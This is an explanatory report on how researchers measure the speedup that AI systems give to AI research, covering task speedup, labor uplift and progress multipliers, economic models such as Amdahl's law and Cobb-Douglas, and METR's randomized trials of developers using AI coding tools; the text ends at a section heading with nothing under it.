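# Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

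## What it means for AI to speed up AI research

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. The leading AI companies now use their own AI systems for a growing share of this work. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes its own shift in *When AI builds itself*. In 2023, its staff copied short pieces of code from a chatbot. By 2026, they were handing hours of work to agents, which are programs that write and run code and pass parts of the job to other agents. Companies and outside researchers have tried to measure how much this use of AI speeds up research. Their figures differ widely, partly because they measure different things.

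### How a new model comes about

An AI model starts as a very large set of random numbers. To train it, a company uses its chips to run text and practice problems through the model, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers toward better answers. Much of the research is a search for ways to improve this process. To test an idea, such as a different mix of data, a researcher writes the code, trains a small model with the change and compares it with a small model without it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the other work this research requires at the company. Staff write evaluations to judge the models, build software to test ideas at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behavior during training, and work the winning ideas into the main training run. A failure at any of these steps can hold up the rest.

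Chips are scarce throughout the research process. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) describes a typical month in which the big training run uses most of a company's computing power, or "compute", and several teams share the rest. Each team trains one small model a week, and its members do even smaller runs in between to find bugs. Ideas that do well are tested at larger scales, and a few are used in the big run.

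The people who do AI research fall roughly into two groups, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a July 2025 expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and allocate compute. Research engineers write the experiment code, watch runs for crashes, fix bugs and assemble datasets. At the time of the workshop, AI was helping most with engineering, especially coding.

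The three main inputs to a new model are people, experiment compute (for testing ideas) and training compute (for the final run). AI assistants add to the first directly and to the other two only indirectly, by helping staff get more out of the same chips. Researchers account for that gain using effective compute. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, defines the growth in effective compute between two models as the factor by which a company would have had to scale up compute to get from the weaker model to the stronger one without any new algorithms. For example, a company that doubles its chips and develops algorithms that need half the compute for the same result increases its effective compute fourfold.

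### Five measures

Task speedup is how many times faster people finish a task with AI than without it. It is the easiest measure to understand but also the easiest to misread, because people change what they work on when some work takes less time. METR (2026), a survey of technical workers, gives the example of a researcher who has AI build an interactive dashboard for some data. The speedup is large because the dashboard would have taken far longer to build without AI, but the dashboard hardly matters to the project.

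Value uplift allows for this by measuring how many times more valuable a worker's total output is with AI, whatever the worker now chooses to do. In a note on the economics of task switching, METR (2026) shows that value uplift should lie between the speedup on the tasks people did before AI and the speedup on the tasks they do now. Timing people on their old tasks understates value uplift because it misses what they gain by moving toward work that AI has made faster, while timing them on their new tasks overstates it because they would never have attempted some of those tasks without AI. This ordering depends on people dividing their time sensibly and judging correctly where AI helps, and METR warns that it can reverse when they don't.

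Labor uplift applies to a whole research staff. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, defines it through a hypothetical trade in which a company gives up all AI assistance and, in return, everyone works X times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking. The labor uplift is the value of X at which the company would not care whether it made the trade. Redwood Research distinguishes this from hiring X times as many people, which would be worth much less.

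The share of research work that AI systems do depends heavily on whether one counts hours, lines of code, tasks, value, or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). This share is also hard to convert into the other measures. If a person spends a morning learning enough about a problem to instruct an agent, it is unclear whether the person or the agent did that part of the work.

Finally, the progress multiplier is the pace of AI progress with AI assistance divided by the pace without it, other inputs being equal. Kokotajlo and Lifland express it as the number of weeks of work without AI that would match one week with it. They count only progress in algorithms and data. Models also improve because companies buy more chips, so the multiplier for AI progress as a whole is smaller.

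All five can differ for the same people on the same day. Suppose a team of ten has five engineers, who spend half of an eight-hour day on documents and half on code. A document takes an hour with or without AI. A code change used to take five hours and now takes one. Each engineer still finishes four documents a day, but now finishes four code changes instead of four-fifths of one. These numbers, and the formula for value below, come from METR's note. The other five people are scientists, who choose ideas and interpret results, and AI doesn't help them. Agents type 90% of the team's code.

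| Measure | This team | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Task speedup | 5 | One code change. Over an engineer's whole present day it is 3 (24 hours of work in 8); over the old day's work, 1.7 (8 hours in 4.8) |
| Value uplift | 2.2 for an engineer, 1 for a scientist | Value as the square root of documents times code changes, so that a pile of one without the other is worth little |
| Labor uplift | 1.6 | The average of 2.2 and 1, if both halves of the team matter equally and their contributions simply add up |
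| Share of research work | 90% or 0% | Lines of code, or decisions about what to try |
| Progress multiplier | About 1.2 | Redwood Research's rough conversion from labor uplift, for a company made up of such teams and no extra chips |

The company could truthfully call its coding five times faster and 90% automated while its models improved only 20% faster than they would have otherwise. The final drop, from a labor uplift of 1.6 to a 1.2-fold speedup in AI progress, occurs because experiments still need chips and part of AI progress comes from larger training runs. Redwood Research's constants are guesses, but it is hard to dispute that AI progress speeds up by less than labor does. On the same assumptions, even a labor uplift of 4 would make AI progress only about 1.75 times as fast.

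### Capability, use and effect

AI's capability is what it could do in research, its use is how much researchers rely on it, and its effect is how much faster models improve because of it. Much confusion comes from treating evidence about one of these as an answer about another, and the effect does not follow from capability and use.

One of Anthropic's tests illustrates the difference between what a model can do and how much it speeds up research. The company gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In April 2026, its Mythos Preview model made the code about 52 times faster on average. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. But the goal and scoring were fixed in advance, and the result doesn't show how often Anthropic's researchers face problems like this. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*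 (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that standard tests, called benchmarks, mostly cover software engineering, and that nobody knows how directly the scores translate into productivity once agents have to fit into a real organization.

AI use is easier to measure than its effect on research speed. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its research staff were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, and some of those hours go to work that no one would have paid a person to do. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind such metrics. Its researchers also ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, but the company's compute had grown a good deal over the same period, so the increase cannot all be attributed to agents.

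### Faster than what?

Every claim of acceleration needs a baseline. Three figures about Anthropic, all from 2026, have three different ones.

In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI. In the second quarter, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, when chatbots were already helping. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compared how fast the company's models were improving with their own earlier pace and found that the pace had roughly doubled. The baseline was the period from March 2024 to October 2025, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). An Associated Press story in Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid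 slowdown calls* (2026), reduced that nineteen-month period to "a year ago".

The multiplier depends on the baseline. Suppose that, compared with having no AI, AI assistance made progress 1.2 times as fast in 2025 and 1.8 times as fast in 2026. The multiplier for 2026 is then 1.8 relative to no AI, but 1.5 relative to the pace of 2025 with the same chips and staff.

A world with no AI at all is the cleanest baseline in principle, but it gets harder to picture every year, as companies hire, plan and write software on the assumption that agents are available. Some definitions therefore allow the AI of a past date. Redwood Research offers "only 2020 AIs" as an alternative to none, and Kokotajlo and Lifland rule out systems from after 2024. Another baseline is an earlier pace of progress, which has the practical advantage that both sides of the comparison happened. METR used one in a forecasting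 exercise, where a threefold acceleration meant two years with as much growth in effective compute as the six years from 2018 to 2024. But this comparison also includes the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime, including new chips and new staff. Researchers then have to estimate how much of the faster pace is due to AI, which is the problem of attribution. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic.

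Whatever the baseline, a company cannot go through the same period both with and without AI, so its pace without AI remains a guess. For single tasks, researchers can do better by randomly assigning which tasks a developer may do with AI and comparing the averages. But such experiments are getting harder to run. METR (2026) reported in February that a growing share of developers did not want to do half their work without AI, even at $50 an hour, and that 30% to 50% were holding back tasks they did not want to do without it. The people and tasks that drop out are probably those with the most to gain from AI, which pushes the estimates down. People who are asked to estimate how long their work would have taken without AI tend to overestimate its benefit. In METR's early 2025 trial, developers overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average.

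### Recursive self-improvement and the interest of governments

Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. If each system built a better successor in less time than the last one took, progress could compound. The early computer scientist I. J. Good described this possibility in 1964 as an "intelligence explosion". It is an open question whether the feedback would be strong enough to sustain itself, and economists have begun to model it, as METR's *Notes* record.

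Research can speed up a great deal before AI fully automates it. METR (2026) criticized Anthropic for overlooking this possibility in its February 2026 risk report.

Toner and colleagues give governments two reasons to pay attention: people understand and control less of the research as AI does more of it, and faster progress leaves companies, officials and the public less time to notice a dangerous capability and respond. Participants in their workshop disagreed sharply about how likely an intelligence explosion is, but broadly agreed that it is possible and warrants preparation. They also worried that a large acceleration could happen secretly inside a company, with little visible from outside until the resulting systems were in use. At the time, almost everything outsiders knew about automation came from what companies chose to publish. OpenAI now says the law should require companies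 to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement.

Anyone who wants to limit automated AI research, or attach conditions to it, needs a way to tell when it is happening and how much it matters. A limit on the share of AI-written code would apply to the imaginary team immediately, even though AI speeds up its progress only modestly. A limit on the progress multiplier would address the speedup itself, but enforcing it would require knowing how fast the team would have progressed without AI, which no one can observe.

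### The kinds of evidence

Researchers cannot measure the progress multiplier directly, so they estimate it in several ways. Trials with developers measure how long particular people take to do particular tasks with and without AI. These trials come closest to a true comparison, but they are expensive. Company records show what staff and agents do, such as the code they merge, the tokens they use and the experiments they start. The records cover far more work than any trial, but people naturally choose to use AI where it helps.

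Surveys record what people believe. They are cheap, and a company can survey its own staff, even about models that no outsider has used. Tests of AI agents score them on set tasks. Other people can repeat these tests, though test designers favor tasks that are easy to grade. Trends in the scores from one model to the next come closest to measuring AI progress itself, regardless of its cause.

METR's outside investigation at Anthropic combined several of these. Over 11 weeks, its team examined internal data on released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

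## How faster work turns into faster progress

Converting a task speedup into the progress multiplier takes three steps: from single tasks to a researcher's whole job, from researchers to better algorithms, and from better algorithms to better models. Economists and forecasters have a simple formula for each step, but every formula contains at least one number that nobody has measured well, and the final answer can change severalfold depending on that number.

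### From tasks to researchers

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a computation helps only as much as that part matters. In the usual form of Amdahl's law, a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest takes as long as before. The whole job then becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it 4 times faster. Work that took eight hours now takes five, one for coding and four for everything else. The formula gives an overall speedup of 1/(0.5 + 0.5/4) = 1.6. Even if coding took no time, the speedup would be only 2, because the other four hours of work would remain.

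If everyone at a company works like this researcher, 1.6 is a rough estimate of labor uplift. It is probably a little low, since Amdahl's law leaves out what people gain by changing their mix of work.

### From researchers to models

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Economists often combine two inputs with a Cobb-Douglas production function, which here reads

pace of algorithmic progress = labor^a × (experiment compute)^(1 − a)

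where a, between 0 and 1, is the weight on labor. Doubling both inputs doubles the pace, and doubling only one does less. If the two count equally and compute stays the same, a labor uplift of 1.6 makes algorithmic progress 1.6^0.5 ≈ 1.26 times as fast.

The last conversion is a weighted average, since the growth rates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency add up to that of effective compute. In this example, coding four times faster makes algorithmic progress 1.26 times as fast. If algorithms supply half of the growth in effective compute and AI leaves the other half unchanged, overall AI progress is 0.5 × 1.26 + 0.5 ≈ 1.13 times as fast.

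The result depends on the constants used. The 1.2 for the imaginary team of ten came from Redwood Research, which gives labor a weight of 0.55 and attributes two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms. It also considers labor weights of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. For a company with a labor uplift of 4, overall progress would be about 1.3 times as fast with a weight of 0.3 and 2.1 times as fast with a weight of 0.7.

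Company budgets give a hint about the right weight. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that a company using its money well spends on each input in proportion to its weight. Otherwise it could speed up research without spending more, by moving money between chips and people. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, which would put the weight on labor near Redwood Research's low value. But that estimate dates from 2024, before agents did much of the work, and Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what companies spend on running AI for their own research.

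### How easily one input replaces another

Amdahl's law and Cobb-Douglas differ in how well more of one input can make up for less of another. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution (σ). It is zero for left and right shoes, since an extra left shoe is useless without a right one to match, while for butter and margarine it is very high. Cobb-Douglas falls in between, with σ = 1, so extra code can partly make up for a shortage of thinking, but each further piece of code helps less.

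A more general formula covers all these cases. If coding took a share β of research time before AI and is now g times faster, and people divide their time in the best way, then

labor uplift = [β × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1))

With σ = 0, meaning that coding and other work cannot substitute for each other, this becomes Amdahl's law. In the example above, where β is 0.5 and g is 4, labor uplift is 1.6 if σ is 0, 2 if σ is 1 (the Cobb-Douglas case) and 2.5 if σ is 2. Even a trial that measured the fourfold coding speedup perfectly would not show which of these uplifts is correct.

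### What eight times as much code implies

In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to avoid this problem by starting from how much code people produce instead of how fast they produce it. Kwa took the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic and assumed that a line of code was worth as much as before, that researchers divide their time to get the most research done, and that AI speeds up only coding.

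In the simplest version, research output is code^β × (other work)^(1 − β), where β is the weight on coding. If code increases by a factor of M and other work stays constant, labor uplift is M^β. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, labor uplift is 8^0.5 ≈ 2.83.

For other elasticities, Kwa derived the relation M = g^σ / U^(σ − 1), where U is labor uplift. The answer barely moves:

| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speedup needed to explain the code | Share of time now spent coding | Labor uplift |
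|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, people will spend less time on it as it gets faster, so only a very large speedup can explain an eightfold rise in code output. That speedup also frees a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, people will spend more time on it, so a modest speedup can explain the same rise. Both cases imply similar overall progress. This is partly luck, because the results are closest when code output has risen about 7.4-fold, which is near the eightfold rise here. The extreme case, in which code and other work are needed in fixed proportions like left and right shoes, is impossible here because code output could then at most double.

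Kwa also tried a version in which AI speeds up low-stakes code much more than high-stakes code. That lowered the range to 2.33 to 2.66, and his central estimate is about 2.5.

The results in the table are stable as σ varies, but Kwa held β at 0.5 throughout and said he was quite unsure of it. The simple formula gives exactly 2 if coding used to take a third of research time, and 4.3 if it took 70%.

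A bigger weakness is the assumption that each additional line of code is worth as much as an old one. AI may write more lines for the same task. Ten developers in METR's early 2025 trial did tasks both with and without AI, and their completed changes were somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long with it. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold rise by the middle of that range leaves a 4.4-fold rise and a labor uplift of around 2. Kwa doubts that longer code explains much more of the rise than that, because output per person more than tripled between the end of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, a period when AI was already writing most of the code.

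Some of the new code is also for things that hardly matter to the research, like the dashboard mentioned earlier. The model partly accounts for this by giving extra code less and less value, but only if people write code when it is the best use of their time. They may instead write it because it has become fun or because their managers can count it. Some of the code may also help Anthropic's products but not its research.

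Kwa's colleague Nate Rush thinks these problems could invalidate the argument. He estimates that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold, which gives a labor uplift of about 1.6 in the simple formula. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, but this doesn't count against Kwa's estimate, which is much lower. Kwa's estimate could also be too low. If AI makes the rest of a researcher's work even 1.3 times faster, it rises from 2.83 to 3.22.

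The calculation makes it hard to believe that coding agents had done almost nothing for Anthropic's researchers by mid-2026, but it is too imprecise to distinguish a 1.6-fold speedup from a 3-fold one. Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing how its staff divide their time and by having someone check how much of the new code is needed.

### Running the chain backward

Kwa's figure of 2.5 and Redwood Research's constants together imply that Anthropic's overall progress was about 1.4 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Ajeya Cotra, who is also at METR but did not take part in its investigation at Anthropic, works in the opposite direction in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She starts from the investigation's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and asks how much faster the researchers must be working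 if AI is the reason.

AI has not sped up the growth in training compute, so algorithmic progress has to more than double for overall progress to double. If algorithms account for half of overall progress, they must improve three times as fast, because 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2. Cotra thinks a factor of 2.5 to 3 is reasonable but widens the range to 2 to 3 because both the size of the speedup and AI's part in it are uncertain.

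Cotra then gives labor and experiment compute equal weight, so algorithmic progress rises only with the square root of labor. Making it 2 to 3 times faster therefore requires a labor uplift of 4 to 9. This would be enough to double the overall pace at first. Sustaining that pace is harder because researchers who move twice as fast also use up the easy ideas twice as fast. Cotra guesses that after several months the necessary uplift is about 10. She calls this number very uncertain but notes that it is close to what Anthropic's staff informally report.

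Other estimates of the labor uplift needed to double overall progress vary widely. Redwood Research estimates about 5.3x. It understands that about 8x is required in the forecasting model of the AI Futures Project, the group behind Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast. Kwa's figure of 3.5x looks much lower mainly because he leaves out the final conversion from algorithms to models. In April 2026, Anthropic said a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it was then observing. If Anthropic was referring to the fourfold gain its staff had reported, the required uplift would be about 40x, which Redwood Research found very hard to believe.

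The backward calculation magnifies errors that the forward one shrinks. If algorithms keep the two-thirds share that Redwood Research gives them, lowering the weight on labor from 0.7 to 0.3 raises the uplift needed for a doubling from under 4 to over 20. The result depends just as much on the speedup assumed at the start. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's findings imply a speedup of 1.7 from AI, with the rest of the doubling due to other causes. By Cotra's method, a speedup of 1.7 requires a labor uplift of 4 to 6, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. I would therefore read her figure of 10 as a sign that the required uplift is well above 2, and put little weight on the exact number.

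### Amdahl's law and the AI 2027 scenario

Amdahl's law gives a quick check on a labor uplift of 10. If the mix of work is the same as it was before AI, at most a tenth of it can still go at human speed. That tenth has to include all meetings, all hard decisions and any reading that AI does not help with.

Critics have used the same reasoning against much larger speedups. In AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025, AI systems that outdo the best human researchers speed up algorithmic progress 25-fold, and superintelligent ones speed it up 250-fold. Steve Newman argues in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025) that research consists of many activities, and that AI is much better at some than at others. If the activities it barely helps with make up just 1% of the work, research can never go more than about 100 times as fast.

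Defenders of the scenario replied that Newman had misread its milestones. They define a superhuman AI researcher as one at least as good as the best people at every part of the job, so no part stays at human speed. If it is only as good as a person at the difficult 1% of the work but thinks 30 times faster, the maximum speedup rises from 100x to 3,000x. Newman later accepted that he had misunderstood the milestone, though he still found the very high speedups hard to believe.

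The reply works for an AI system that meets the definition. It does not apply to the years before such a system exists, when people still do whatever AI cannot, and companies are now reporting speedups for that period. It also omits experiments, since an AI system that thinks 30 times faster still has to wait for experiments to run on the chips.

### Can labor stand in for compute?

One objection to the idea that AI could rapidly improve its own software is that progress requires compute-heavy experiments, and past some point more thinking may not help without more chips. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, ranks this among the strongest objections in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

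How much extra labor speeds up algorithmic progress depends on the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute. Suppose the two have equal weight, and labor rises tenfold while compute stays fixed. In the Cobb-Douglas case, where the elasticity is 1, progress becomes 3.2 times as fast, and adding more labor would keep speeding it up. With an elasticity of 0.5, progress becomes only 1.8 times as fast, and even unlimited labor could not more than double its speed. Cotra's calculation would then have no solution, because no labor uplift could make algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast.

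Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how the companies' mix of researchers and chips changed with the relative price of the two. Both later joined Cunningham in writing the economics paper, which describes the results as inconclusive. An experiment that gave teams random amounts of staff and compute would answer the question, but it would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest, as a cheaper option, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

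Past hiring gives some reason to doubt that compute is a hard limit. A few years ago, the leading companies had a small fraction of today's chips. If labor could not substitute for compute at all, more researchers would have been nearly useless to them, yet Anthropic and OpenAI doubled or tripled their headcount every year from 2022 to 2024. They were also buying chips quickly, so their hiring rules out only the view that labor cannot substitute for compute at all. Researchers with more time can also get more out of each chip by catching bugs before a run starts or testing an idea on a smaller model first. But companies have little compute to move from final training runs into experiments. Those runs used only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

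A company can also respond to faster researchers by buying them more chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to do this. The extra compute greatly reduces the labor uplift needed to explain a given speedup. With Redwood Research's constants, making algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast requires a labor uplift of 5.3 if compute is unchanged, but only 2.5 if experiment compute also grows 2.5-fold beyond its old trend. Tadepalli concludes that in the second case, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. Inferring a large labor uplift from faster progress therefore requires knowing how much experiment compute grew in the same months.

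Even full automation of AI research might have a limited immediate effect. Forethought estimates that AI able to do all of this research would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. It based the estimate partly on surveys of AI researchers and partly on a Cobb-Douglas model.

### How fast the returns diminish

Progress after that first jump depends on how quickly good ideas run out. Cunningham and colleagues start from a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones, in which the rate of discovery depends on how much research people do and how much they have already discovered. In fields from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research.

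For AI, they measure the return to research as the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that efficiency and effort have both tripled every year, which makes the return about 1. A company must then keep tripling its effort every year to keep its algorithms improving at the same rate.

Under this rule, a faster pace takes increasing research effort to sustain. If Anthropic's algorithms improved 2.5 times as fast for three months, their efficiency would be about 1.5 times what it would otherwise have been, and maintaining that speed would take 1.5 times the research effort. With half the weight on labor and no additional compute, the required labor uplift would rise from about 6 to about 14. Cotra's figure of 10 is therefore on the low side, unless the acceleration built up gradually or ideas run out more slowly than the rule assumes.

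AI may also be using up the ideas within its reach. The economics paper *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent optimizing an algorithm to a robot that helps with a harvest by picking the apples it can reach. It describes how this could produce a temporary burst of growth. If the low-level code that runs on the chips is already half as efficient as it could be, AI can at most double its speed. And if training consists of two necessary processes and AI improves only one, the other eventually accounts for most of the cost, as in Amdahl's law.

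Cunningham and colleagues also ask how strong the feedback must be for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Gaining one point requires roughly 15% better algorithms. If the return to research is 1, that improvement takes 15% more research effort, so the acceleration sustains itself only if each new point makes research at least 15% more productive. They estimate from engineers' reported uplift that research productivity has actually risen about 9% per point since coding agents appeared.

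The gap between 9% and 15% offers limited reassurance because the threshold depends on uncertain estimates. They calculate it from an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also list an estimate of ten times, which covers the whole of training. Using that estimate and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7%, so the condition would already be met. An estimate of 2.5 times a year for the largest models raises it to about 18%. Research effort may also have grown faster than they assume, now that companies run so many agents, which would raise the threshold.

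Forethought is more confident that the feedback is strong enough. It finds that AI software has probably been improving faster than research effort has grown, so once AI can do all the research, progress would speed up further despite diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues don't think the feedback is that strong today, but they see the gain per point rising. Lifland and colleagues reach the same view from METR's later findings.

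In a note on the paper for METR (2026), two of its authors list factors that could keep an acceleration from lasting, including shortages of data and compute and AI skills too narrow to help with the rest of research. They do not find the evidence for any of these factors overwhelming. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team at Anthropic likewise saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further.

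## Trials and field data on software developers

The formulas for converting a coding speedup into faster AI progress require a measured speedup as input. Researchers have tried to measure this speedup using randomized trials and records from companies and code-sharing sites.

### METR's trial of early 2025 tools

Some of the first randomized trials of AI coding tools used artificial tasks. In one, developers wrote a very basic web server, and those with AI were 56% faster. That task required no knowledge of an existing program, and the AI's training data probably contained many similar tasks. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial that used real work instead.

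The 16 participants were experienced open-source developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed tasks that the project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and broke up any that would take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. METR paid the developers $150 an hour. They recorded their screens and reported their own working time, including time spent on corrections that reviewers asked for.

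The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 of them with AI available. Those 136 took 19% longer than the rest, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The task speedup was therefore about 0.84, where 1 means no difference. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the developers' forecasts suggest that the tasks with AI available were, by chance, slightly harder, and the 19% figure corrects for this.

The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After the trial, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. METR also offered 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts money for accurate predictions of the result. On average, the economists predicted a cut of 39% and the machine learning experts a cut of 38%.

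The developers' forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would take long, but they misjudged the effect of AI. This misjudgment matters beyond 2025 because newer tools could have turned the slowdown into a speedup without making people any better at judging its size. In its 2026 survey, METR found that its own staff gave lower estimates of AI's value than any other group, perhaps because they had this result in mind.

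### Why the developers slowed down

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations, using the recordings, interviews and comparisons between groups of tasks. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear answer for the other nine. With so few developers, they could not test any of the explanations rigorously.

The slowdown has five likely causes. The developers knew their code so well that AI had little to add, and they slowed down more on the kinds of task they had done before. The AI tools lacked the unwritten knowledge that the developers relied on, such as why an odd-looking line has to stay for the sake of older software. The tools also made more mistakes in large, complicated projects. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and all of them said they had to modify AI-written code. Finally, the developers overrated AI, so they kept using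 it where it didn't help.

The screen recordings show that with AI available, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking output and doing nothing visible. They spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting.

One participant, the only active maintainer of a program that imitates much of a web browser, did nine tasks with AI and ten without. The agents kept breaking the project's conventions, even with many examples in neighboring files, so the maintainer had to check everything and keep rewriting the instructions. A batch of tests forecast to take one hour took more than four. The maintainer found getting the agent to do repetitive work more fun than doing it by hand, like a game, but doubted it was faster. Such enjoyment could explain part of the gap between what developers felt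 and what METR measured.

Only 44% of the participants had used Cursor before, but they slowed down about as much as the rest, and nobody clearly improved over the first 30 to 50 hours. This is evidence against the common objection that the participants didn't know how to use the tools. Developers may have slowed down because they did more thorough work with AI. They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour with it, but a difference that large could easily arise by chance, and those who noticed their tasks growing slowed down less than the others.

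The setting also differs from an AI company in ways that probably make AI less useful. Researchers at AI companies write many short programs, each for a single experiment, that don't have to meet the standards of a ten-year-old public project. Staff at a fast-growing company often work on code that someone else wrote. They also tend to be skilled users of AI, with access to models that nobody else has. If a few people gain a great deal, as may happen in research, an average over 16 developers can fail to show it. Becker and colleagues say their result is consistent with large speedups on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

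The trial is therefore good evidence that popular tools could slow experts down in early 2025 without the experts noticing. It is weak evidence about AI companies at that time, and very weak evidence about the effect of today's agents.

### The follow-up trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025, when more developers were starting to use agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. METR (2026) reported data on 57 developers, 143 projects and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and the others worked on a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones.

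| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval | Task speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Follow-up, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Follow-up, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both new intervals include zero, so neither group shows a clear speedup. METR thinks AI was probably making developers faster by early 2026, but it bases this largely on conversations with participants. It calls its data very weak evidence of how much faster they were.

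The main problem was that people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants withheld some tasks. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave people less reason to accept working without AI, but METR thinks higher expectations of AI mattered more.

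A small example shows how withheld tasks affect the result. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours without AI. AI cuts six of them to 3.6 hours each and the other four to one hour each.

| Tasks the developer submits | Hours by hand | Hours with AI | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 40 | 25.6 | −36% |
| The six ordinary tasks and two of the others | 32 | 23.6 | −26% |
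| The six ordinary tasks only | 24 | 21.6 | −10% |

A coin flip can't correct this, because it only divides up the tasks that the developer submits. The trial in the last row would correctly measure the effect on those six tasks but miss most of the benefit to the developer. A larger trial in which developers chose tasks the same way would produce a narrower interval around the same misleading estimate. The measured average across developers also falls if those who gain most don't take part.

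Nobody knows how large this bias was, because the missing tasks left no data. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) roughly estimated it. TFD put the speedup at 6% across the whole sample, 12% for tasks on which developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, 5% for the other tasks, and 25% for the developer who gained most. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing, and that the missing ones had gains near the top of the observed range, which raised the overall speedup to 20%. TFD deliberately chose high values, but the true speedup could still exceed 20%, because the trial included few tasks that would take 20 hours without AI and two hours with it.

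Even among tasks that entered the trial, some developers were less likely to finish those they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers give up on the longest tasks, the completed ones understate how long work takes without AI. Agents also made time harder to record. A developer might start an agent on one task and spend the next 50 minutes on another, and it is unclear which task those minutes belong to. Counting them for both makes AI look slower than it was.

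One bias may instead make METR's figures too high. Some developers chose different kinds of work because AI was good at it, so the time they saved may exceed the value they gained. On balance, METR still believes its figures are too low. It notes that the missing tasks and people seem to be a minority, which limits the error. But they probably include the heaviest users of AI, who are likely the most similar to an AI company's staff.

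### Other ways to run the experiment

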